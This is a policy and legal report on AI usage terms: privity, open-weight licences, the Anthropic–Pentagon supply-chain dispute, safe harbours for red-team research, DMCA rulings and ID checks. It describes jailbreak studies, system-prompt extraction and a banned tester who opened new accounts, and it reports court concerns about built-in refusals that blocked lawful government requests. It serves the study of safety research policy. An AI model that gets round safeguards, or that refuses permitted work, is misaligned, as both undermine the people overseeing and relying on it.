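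### People who receive the output

Under the rule of privity, a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for 500 fake product reviews and sells them to a shopkeeper, who posts them online. The user has broken the chatbot's usage policy, but the shopkeeper hasn't, even if they know where the reviews came from, because they never accepted the policy. The chatbot's company can close the user's account, but that doesn't remove the reviews.

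Companies can partly address the problem of people who haven't accepted their terms by making customers responsible for them, as OpenAI does in its business terms. OpenAI can then hold a customer accountable for an end user's breach, but it has no agreement with the end user unless that person also accepted its terms. Obligations also stop passing from one person to the next when someone shares a text or picture without conditions.

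Copyright binds even people who have agreed to nothing, but AI companies probably own no copyright in their models' answers. Henderson and Lemley point out that it would be bizarre for a dictionary's publisher to control how readers use a word they learned from it. Privity, the rule that a contract binds only its parties, also helps to explain why courts that follow *ProCD* enforce such contracts. A restriction that bound everyone who received the text would look much more like a copyright, and federal law would be more likely to displace it.

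Privity matters most for distillation. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. Such a buyer may never have accepted Anthropic's ban on training with Claude's answers. Anthropic could sue for interference with its contracts, as Reddit has sued Anthropic. But it would probably have to show that the buyer knew about the contracts and helped cause the breach, which is difficult if the vendor collected the transcripts before the buyer got involved.

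For harms such as sexual images of real people, statutes bind more people than contracts do. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 prohibits publishing intimate images without consent. It applies to people who pass an image on, even if they never had an account with the company whose model made it.

### People who download the weights

Of the 30 developers Klyman studied in 2024, 12 had released the weights of their flagship models. Some of those 12 put their use restrictions in the model's licence, as BigScience, an international research collaboration, did for its language model BLOOM.

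Model weights probably have no copyright, so their licence may work only as a contract, which under the privity rule generally binds only the parties to it. If the weights had a copyright, the licence would bind even someone who got the file from a friend. A person who downloads a model from the developer's official page may click to accept the licence, then modify the model and post the new version elsewhere. The next person to download it may never see the licence.

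People have used open models in ways that developers commonly forbid. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly modify open image generators to make intimate images of others without their consent. They cite *People v. Sol Ecom*, a lawsuit filed in a California court in August 2024 that describes how people had adapted open-source models for this purpose. Klyman lists pornography among the content that use policies commonly prohibit, so at least some of these people probably broke the models' licences.

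Public lawyers brought the lawsuit in the name of the people of California, seeking an injunction and civil penalties under the state's unfair competition law. They didn't need a contract with the defendants or a copyright in the models. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had taken no legal action beyond Meta's abandoned takedown notices.

Researchers are trying to build some protection into the weights. In 2023 Henderson and four colleagues proposed a way to make a model harder to adapt for harmful purposes. They accepted that an attacker with unlimited resources and full access to the weights could always break such a safeguard, so it could only increase the effort required. A licence adds no effort for someone willing to ignore it, including a banned user who has switched to an open model. It probably has more effect on established businesses, which have reputations to protect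 and lawyers who read licences.

### The Pentagon rejects Anthropic's limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, concerned two limits on the use of Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail how the dispute developed.

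American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of contractors that had accepted a looser usage policy than the commercial one. That policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and strike a target by itself.

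Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it couldn't see the Department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. Anthropic therefore had little more technical control than a developer that has published a model's weights, although it knew who was using the model and could refuse to supply the next one.

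In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop those too. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

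Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to make the Department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March.

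Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Department objected to a private company limiting lawful operations. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Department, made the same objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that a supplier of critical AI may keep control over lawful military uses.

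Under Secretary Emil Michael added the practical argument that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If so, the Department had good reason to object, since a commander in combat can't wait for a supplier's approval. But an impractical exception procedure is a reason to negotiate a better one or buy from someone else, and doesn't show that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

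### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so it brought two cases. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model it had already delivered. Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department couldn't evaluate them. But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so the argument applied to every supplier. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."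 Lin found that hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile company.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether the model would work when needed. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

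Lin had read similar evidence differently. Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection.

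The wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement. The law before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person" and also covers someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. An American supplier that builds refusals into its model fits the second definition more easily.

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, yet the Department gave it a large contract and acted against it only after it refused the "all lawful uses" clause. The majority concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". The timing is good evidence that the refusal triggered the designation, but it doesn't rule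 out retaliation as a further motive. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael also complained that Anthropic had become increasingly hostile in the press.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law didn't authorise the designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, she had called it "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May.

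On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, since it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

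Even if Anthropic won completely, the Department would not have to accept its limits. Lin wrote that the Department is free to choose its AI supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the relationship with Anthropic collapsed. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reported in that deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI is a competitor. Anthropic could keep its own model out of uses it opposed, but it couldn't stop the Department from pursuing them with another company's model. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which few smaller companies could afford.

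### The company and its own rules

A usage policy is mostly a list of promises that users make to the company. It rarely commits the company to act when someone breaks one. A woman whose former partner uses a chatbot to harass her can report him, but if the company does nothing, she probably can't sue it for breaking the policy, because the company made no promises to her in it.

Newman and Sawicki found that many of the providers that can change their terms at any time also disclaim any duty to obtain meaningful consent. Providers can also waive the rules for chosen customers. Anthropic's policy for the Department, for example, allowed offensive cyber operations that it forbids to ordinary customers. A government may have lawful reasons for operations that would be crimes for a private person. But Anthropic decided which operations to allow, and during the negotiations it offered to loosen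 most of its remaining restrictions. Klyman notes that developers also sign custom contracts with cloud services and other distributors, and that outsiders can't tell how far these contracts alter the published rules.

Outside pressure on AI companies to enforce their policies is weak in the United States. Several companies voluntarily committed to the government to report the appropriate and inappropriate uses of their models, but Klyman points out that the commitments don't require them to enforce any restrictions. China does require enforcement, and its guidance of February 2024 lists 31 risks that providers must guard against. These risks include false and harmful information, but also content that would "subvert state power". A legal duty to enforce can therefore turn providers into censors if the government chooses the wrong rules.

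### Using the terms as a shield

Terms may be more useful to a company when it is sued than when it sues. Newman and Sawicki found that a substantial majority of the AI tools they examined had terms that void negligence claims, cap damages and require users to bring disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction. Of the tools examined, 51% required arbitration and 47% barred class actions, compared with 66% and 65% in a broader study of online terms.

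Almost all the terms also included an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover certain costs the provider incurs. In many cases users guarantee that they won't infringe anyone's copyright, and the provider can demand compensation if they do, even by accident. Newman and Sawicki call users "copyright crumple zones", after the parts of a car that absorb the force of a crash. A user who asks for a picture and gets one that closely resembles a protected work could have to pay the provider's costs, even though the model produced the resemblance.

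The list of forbidden uses can serve the same purpose. If someone sues an AI company over harm that followed a prohibited request, the company can argue that the user broke the rules and was responsible for the harm. The argument is strongest when the user deliberately deceived the company or worked hard to get past its safeguards.

A company's defense that the user broke its terms is weaker if the model readily answered a request that many people make. A written ban may help the person suing, because it suggests that the company foresaw the danger. A court might ask why the company relied on a document that hardly anyone reads when it could have trained the model to refuse. A breach of contract also doesn't prove that the user alone caused the harm, since the company designed the product and decided how to monitor it.

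Privity also limits how far the terms protect the company. A scam victim who has never used the chatbot hasn't agreed to arbitration or to a cap on damages. The victim can sue without those obstacles, but still has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and that its failure contributed to the loss. Users who accepted the terms face more obstacles, even where a clause is invalid. Newman and Sawicki cite research suggesting that void terms can still deter people from making claims.

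## What do the terms do to independent safety research?

AI companies' terms make much independent safety research a breach of contract, because testing a safeguard usually means asking a model for something the usage policy forbids. Researchers who do this from their own accounts run little risk of prosecution, and there are no reports of a developer suing a researcher for breaking its terms. But they can lose their accounts, and as of 2026 each developer still mostly decides which testers of its products to protect.

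### Why a safety test looks like misuse

Red teaming means probing a system for harmful or faulty behaviour so that it can be reported. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a study in which researchers took thirteen "forbidden scenarios", including malware, fraud and hate speech, from OpenAI's own usage policy and tried jailbreaks on each. Successful jailbreaks made the model produce content the policy banned, and even the failed ones were attempts to get it.

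The company's records of such a study look much like those of a persistent misuser. The main difference is what the researchers do afterwards, which a classifier reading the conversation cannot detect. In the studies the Office reviewed, researchers published only a few examples, shortened or redacted the harmful answers, or withheld them altogether.

Some tests involve no forbidden requests. For example, a researcher might look for racial bias by sending a model the same CV under different names and comparing the answers. The terms conflict most with tests of whether a safeguard fails, since the only direct way to find out is to try to make it fail.

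### What Longpre and colleagues found

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and 21 co-authors, including Klyman and Henderson, compared the policies of seven developers and drew on informal discussions with colleagues who test AI systems. They wrote that they had run into these obstacles themselves, so the paper is partly testimony from the people affected.

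"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited common methods of safety testing, such as jailbreaks. It also checked whether each developer explained its enforcement to users and allowed appeals, and listed the companies known to have suspended people doing research in the public interest.

| Developer | Model | Gave users some justification for enforcement | Had an appeals process | Had suspended researchers |
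|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Gemini | Yes | None found | None known |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | No | None found | Yes |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 2 | No | None found | None known |
| Midjourney | Midjourney v6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Command | No | None found | None known |

The entries describe early 2024, and some soon went out of date. Anthropic, for example, was counting appeals by the second half of that year. Meta's lack of suspensions is weak evidence that it tolerated such research, because researchers could download Llama 2 and test it on their own computers, where Meta had no account to close. Independent testers favoured Llama for that reason. They also favoured OpenAI's models because they were powerful and widely used, and because OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely.

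Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check them. The public case involves Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who tested whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted pictures. After he first reported his results, Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too without refunding his subscriptions. It also changed its terms to forbid using the service to "try to violate" other people's intellectual property rights, with legal action or a permanent ban as possible penalties. Testing whether the generator infringes copyright requires trying to make it infringe, so the new clause also covers testers.

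In the discussions, researchers described how they adapted to the risk. Some waited to see what happened to the first people to try a method. Others studied text because it was safer, even when images or software tools might have been more revealing, or shared a serious flaw only with close contacts. They also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its research programmes.

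This evidence is thin, as the paper partly concedes. Its sample leaves out people who never started a project because they feared the consequences, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But the sample consists of researchers with a grievance, which could make the problem look larger. The Copyright Office noted that many published studies had tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without reporting any trouble. One study, however, left Baidu's Ernie chatbot out of its main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts, and ran only a small test on it. The terms had probably narrowed research and steered it towards more tolerant companies, without stopping it.

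### The two proposed safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily offer two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish researchers who follow stated rules.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not threaten or sue anyone who tested its systems in good faith. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim against researchers for circumventing safeguards, and waive any terms that forbade the work. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days. They would also have to avoid harming users and stop testing if they came across other people's data.

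The proposal's most important condition is that companies give up the final say on whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already offered some protection for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that judgment. Researchers whose findings embarrass the company need protection most, yet they can rely on it least under those terms. Under the proposal, they could justify their conduct in court.

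A company can waive its own legal claims against researchers, but it cannot exempt them from criminal law. A researcher who knowingly gets an image generator to produce sexual images of children may be committing a crime in some countries, whatever the purpose.

Under the technical safe harbour, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. It would also set up independent and timely review of research proposals, and could not refuse a project for being against its interests. The technical safe harbour probably matters more in practice than the legal one, because developers often ban accounts but rarely go to court. The legal one still has some value, since Henderson and Lemley reported that AI companies have sent legal threats to researchers whose published results they disliked.

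### Sandvig v. Barr

Before AI chatbots became popular, another group of academics asked a court whether research that breaks a website's terms is a crime. Christian Sandvig and his colleagues wanted to test whether employment websites discriminate by race and gender. They planned to create false profiles that differed in these traits and compare how the sites responded, much as investigators of housing discrimination send matched pairs of applicants to ask about the same home. The websites' terms forbade false information. In 2016 the researchers sued the government before anyone had charged them. They argued that the CFAA, if it covered their plans, violated their First Amendment right to free speech, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Sandvig v. Barr*.

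In 2018 Judge John Bates ruled that the CFAA did not prohibit most of what the researchers planned, but did prohibit creating fictitious accounts on employment sites, according to the ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*. He therefore let the free speech claim over those accounts go ahead. In March 2020 he concluded that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA, so he dismissed the case as moot without deciding the constitutional question. According to Engadget's *Court finds algorithm bias studies don't violate US anti-hacking law* (2020), he thought breaking the terms could at most lead to civil liability, and he noted that websites often bury their terms or write them cryptically.

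The researchers lost their lawsuit but got the narrow reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act they wanted, as *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, pointed out. The ACLU of DC, which represented them, was more cautious because the ruling was one judge's opinion and came with no order. *Van Buren* gave the same reading much firmer support the following year.

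A researcher who jailbreaks a model from an account in their own name is in a stronger legal position than Sandvig, who needed to lie to the websites. Someone in Southen's position is in a weaker one, because he kept returning after Midjourney had banned him, and a company can argue that a ban revokes permission and makes further access unauthorized. Under the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, prosecutors should decline cases of good-faith security research, which might protect a banned tester. But the policy defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", and it isn't clear that racial bias or a copied film character qualifies.

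### The refused copyright exemption

Researchers also worried that jailbreaking might violate the DMCA's ban on circumvention. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on the Copyright Office's advice. One already covers good-faith security research, but supporters of AI research feared that it might not extend to tests for bias and other harmful output. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, and the Hacking Policy Council asked the Office to extend the proposed exemption to other harmful output. A group of academics that included Klyman and Longpre also supported a wider exemption for research into AI "trustworthiness".

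The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office on 15 April 2024, the day before its hearings began, and Senator Mark Warner wrote in May. Both letters stressed the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI systems, and the first showed that the department that prosecutes hacking supported it. But the Office had to decide the narrower question of whether the DMCA was what hindered the researchers.

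Groups representing app makers and copyright owners opposed the exemption. So did the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that it would cover any disc player with AI in it. A lawyer for the copyright owners told the hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

In October 2024 Shira Perlmutter, head of the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the DMCA exemption. She thought the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright law, but found that the DMCA did not prevent it. She attributed the restrictions on researchers to "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms". Even with an exemption, companies could still close researchers' accounts.

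She reached this conclusion by examining each barrier the researchers had described:

- **Accounts.** A login system does control access, and hacking past one could break the DMCA. But a banned researcher who opens a new account enters valid credentials, and most trial courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.
- **Rate limits.** These cap how often a user may send requests. A user gets past one by slowing down, which is closer to obeying the limit than to circumventing it.
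- **Safeguards.** Filters, hidden instructions and safety training don't require a user to supply anything, such as a key, to gain access, and a nearly unlimited variety of prompts passes through them. The system also processes a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.

Perlmutter also worried that an exemption could imply that similar conduct without an exemption was illegal. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes one of her officials, Suzy Wilson, who said the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", the section that contains the ban.

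The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but supported granting the request. It thought the DMCA could apply when someone uses a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives it. It also gave weight to statements from academics that the law itself had deterred them. Perlmutter found those statements too vague, since none identified a project that the DMCA had stopped.

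Her reasoning about the cause is convincing, because Midjourney could have closed Southen's accounts even if it had promised never to bring a DMCA claim. But her reading of the law is less reassuring than it looks, because it does not bind courts. Within months, Microsoft sued the network that had abused its Azure service, claiming that evading content filters violated the DMCA. If a judge accepted that theory against people who used stolen logins, other companies could try it against researchers.

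The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives supporters of new DMCA exemptions until 7 December 2026 to file their evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027. Perlmutter had invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that the DMCA itself was causing them harm. But an exemption like the existing one for security research, which is limited to systems the researcher has lawfully acquired or has permission to test, would do little for someone who wants to test a chatbot on its owner's servers against the owner's wishes. Perlmutter said she would have had serious reservations about going further, because of the risk of abuse and the computing costs companies would bear.

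### What protection researchers have in 2026

Companies have long been more willing to protect people who look for security flaws than people who look for harmful answers. Their promises of protection were originally meant for reports of flaws that let an intruder into a computer, which companies have paid outsiders to find for years. A model that gives racist advice or explains how to commit fraud has no security flaw in the traditional sense, even though the harm may be worse.

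IBM (2025) protects researchers who investigate "a security flaw or vulnerability" and who avoid harming individuals, the public or IBM. A tester who showed that an IBM model discriminated against some job applicants would have trouble fitting that description, and might be accused of harming IBM by publishing the result.

OpenAI went further than the others in 2024. After reading an early draft of a proposal by Longpre and colleagues, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though they thought the scope was still unclear. Its November 2026 usage policy makes its position less clear, because it bans "unsolicited safety testing" as well as the circumvention of safeguards. OpenAI's bug bounty programme also pays outsiders for useful reports of vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws. A cautious researcher would probably conclude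 that OpenAI welcomes reports of security flaws from anyone but expects people who test its models' safety to get permission first.

Anthropic's safe harbour excluded "adversarial testing" when Longpre and colleagues examined it. CyberScoop reported that in January 2026 Anthropic's disclosure policy still set the company's own definition of good-faith security research, and described OpenAI and Anthropic as controlling their security research programmes more tightly than others.

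HackerOne (2026) tried to fill the gap that January with the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt to authorize AI testing and protect testers from legal action. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* explains that it supplements HackerOne's widely used 2022 safe harbor for traditional software, because AI testing often involves methods and results that don't fit the older rules. HackerOne earns money from companies that invite outside testing, so it has a financial interest in the idea. The standard also protects testers only if a developer adopts it, and developers that dislike scrutiny have the least reason to adopt it.

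### Who gets vetted access

Developers also offer access programmes, for which they choose the researchers. OpenAI runs a network of outside red teamers whom it selects from applicants. It commissions the work and decides who does it, and some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, CyberScoop reported. If a hundred members worked ten hours each, they would supply 1,000 hours, roughly half of one full-time employee's year. A second programme lets researchers apply to work on subjects such as safety and misuse.

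Such programmes let the company share unreleased models, pay for the computing and fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. But the company chooses the subject, and a tester who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a shorter version of the proposal, objected that only a fairly small group chosen by the companies had legal authorization to test models already in public use.

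Some people outside that group apply and hear nothing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same work, described researchers who had to choose between waiting for unresponsive programmes and risking their accounts. Artists and journalists may have no university to vouch for them. Critics may not want to ask a company's permission, and the company has little reason to give it.

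The terms also exclude some researchers because of where they are. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so an academic there can't test Claude's safeguards in Chinese without breaking the terms. This could leave flaws undiscovered, because safeguards don't work equally well in every language. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses in less widely used languages among the problems that outside researchers found after release.

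A biologist might get help with an experiment through one of Anthropic's verification programmes, but the programme wouldn't necessarily allow them to publish a study of how easily the safeguards fail.

### Research that needs to copy or take apart a model

Two clauses that companies wrote mainly to restrict competitors also affect researchers. The first is the ban on reverse engineering. Researchers who recovered certain layers of a closed model showed that a company could leak part of its model through its public interface. The finding was useful to developers because a thief could use the same method, but the ban, read literally, would still forbid the research.

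The second is the ban on distillation. Anthropic's version covers training any AI model, so a university team would need permission to use Claude's answers to train a small program that recognises text written by Claude or detects unsafe answers, even though neither program would compete with Claude. OpenAI's ban covers only substitutes for its own models, so it doesn't affect most academic projects. But it now extends to scoring and labelling, so an academic who uses ChatGPT to grade answers for a public test of AI systems may need to consider whether one of OpenAI's rivals will train on those grades.

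The distillation ban also makes it hard to check Anthropic's claim that distilled models can pick up dangerous abilities. The direct test would be to distil Claude and measure what the copy can do, but outside researchers need Anthropic's consent to do that. They could distil an open-weight model instead if its licence allowed it, though the result might not hold for Claude.

In a June 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote that developers advertise the safety of their models based on internal red teaming but don't release evaluations that others can reproduce. Independent researchers and the federal government therefore can't validate the results.

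### Would misusers pose as researchers?

Companies have a serious reason to refuse a broad safe harbour, since fraudsters can easily claim to be researchers. This objection is much weaker against the legal promise than against the technical one.

A misuser posing as a researcher gains little from a promise not to sue, since AI companies rarely take misusers to court. The promise also depends on what a person did, so someone who sent phishing emails, used stolen keys to reach the model, or sold a way around a safeguard instead of reporting it has broken its conditions, even if they call themselves a researcher. HackerOne excludes extortion from its safe harbour for the same reason, and uses the accepted practices of security research to resolve disagreements over good faith.

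A promise not to close accounts is riskier, because the harm may be done before anyone checks who the person was. But this technical safe harbour only lets a tester keep trying. The company can keep its filters on, and its model can still refuse. An impostor would benefit, since people often find jailbreaks by trial and error, but would save only the price of replacement accounts. An honest researcher with one account in their own name loses much more from a ban. Longpre and colleagues warned that the threat of a ban can lead researchers to avoid studying the weaknesses that misusers exploit.

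Prior registration is the lightest of the proposed checks. A researcher would tell the company or an independent body in advance what they planned to test, from which accounts and for how long. Registration can't prove good faith, because an impostor could submit a plausible plan, but it attaches a name to the work and lets reviewers later compare the plan with the account's records. They could then see, for example, that someone who registered a study of hate speech had spent a week on ransomware.

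Longpre and colleagues suggested stricter, independent vetting, in which universities, charities or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing and data with researchers, could decide who gets access. Each institution would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in research on Facebook, acting as an intermediary for studies that used Meta's user data.

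Vetting establishes who someone is but not whether their request is safe. The covert platform whose accounts Anthropic banned in May 2026 served life-science researchers, and a check of academic credentials might well have approved them, including whoever wanted help with the chikungunya proposal. Thieves, who already rotate between ordinary keys, would also have reason to steal keys that protected their users from bans. The vetting proposal raised a different concern, that companies might accept only a few partners or leave out critics. An artist like Southen would still need an institution willing to sponsor him.

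Reviewing bans after the fact avoids excluding anyone in advance. The company bans accounts as it does now, but a suspended researcher can appeal to reviewers who publish their criteria and decisions, ideally including some from outside the company. An impostor gets no extra access unless the appeal succeeds. The drawbacks are delay, which can ruin a study with a deadline, and the number of appeals. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If one in forty had come from someone claiming to be a researcher, and each claim had taken an hour to check, the reviewers would have needed about 10,000 hours, or eleven people working full time for the six months. A large developer could afford that, but more people would soon claim to be researchers once they learned that such claims got a closer reading.

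The checks work better together. Registration would give reviewers something to judge an appeal against, and would reduce the number of people who claim to be researchers only after a ban. Vetting could then be limited to tests where the answer itself would be dangerous. A biased hiring recommendation or a picture that copies a film character does little damage in a researcher's files, so a company could protect those tests without asking for credentials. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus are harmful in anyone's hands, but even there, a tester can often show that a safeguard has failed without obtaining the full answer, by stopping as soon as the model starts to comply and reporting the failure.

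## What could do the work that terms of service cannot?

Several measures could do part of what terms of service cannot. Restricting the strongest models to approved users does the most to prevent serious harm, because it stops everyone else before they can make a request. Identity checks make bans harder to evade, and laws against harmful acts bind people who never accepted a company's terms. But access restrictions and identity checks also shut out people who have done nothing wrong, and laws are usually enforced only after the harm is done.

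### Checking who the user is

Anthropic began requiring a government ID and a live selfie from some Claude users in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. These users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone or computer with a camera, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects the images, turns the selfie into a template of the face's geometry, and compares it with the photo on the document.

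A banned user can create a new email address in a minute, but would need another person's face and documents to pass the identity check again. The check also creates a record of who the user is, in case the company or a prosecutor wants to go to court.

The identity check doesn't stop a thief with a stolen API key, because the requests come through the account of a customer who may already have passed it. A proxy service could also pay people with genuine documents to open accounts for it, though each replacement account would then cost more.

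How well an identity check catches banned users who return depends on what data the company keeps. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is, and that Persona must delete it within limits Anthropic sets. If Persona deleted everything on the day of the check, nobody could tell that a banned person had come back with the same passport. A permanent list of banned faces would solve that problem but create a store of very sensitive data.

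The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes the legal and practical risks. Illinois treats facial geometry as biometric data and fines companies $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting it without proper consent. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case under that law. The chat platform Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, then dropped it after users objected to giving their IDs to a company backed by the investor Peter Thiel's firm. A security incident also revealed about 2,500 accessible Persona files on a system authorised for US government use, though it isn't clear how sensitive they were. These worries are greater with a chatbot because people tell it about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and an ID attaches their legal name to those conversations.

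An Anthropic spokesperson said the ID check applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to keep their access. The company's help page is broader and mentions verification prompts for certain capabilities and during routine checks. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed what share of users will face a check. Claude has tens of millions of monthly users, so even 1% would be hundreds of thousands of people.

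Some honest users can't pass an identity check. Anthropic refuses digital IDs, photocopies and temporary paper documents, which excludes a person whose only ID is on their phone or who is waiting for a replacement card. A dissident may have a valid passport and good reasons not to show it. Requiring ID is easier to justify when the company has specific signs of resale or ban evasion, or when the user wants a capability that could do serious damage.

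### Reserving the strongest models for approved users

Anthropic offers its top model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved for work in those fields.

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company loosens its cybersecurity safeguards by different amounts for three groups of users:

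| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

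Under the programme, ordinary users get a refusal and only approved users get the answer. Unlike a ban, this works before the harm is done, which matters when someone needs only one piece of malware.

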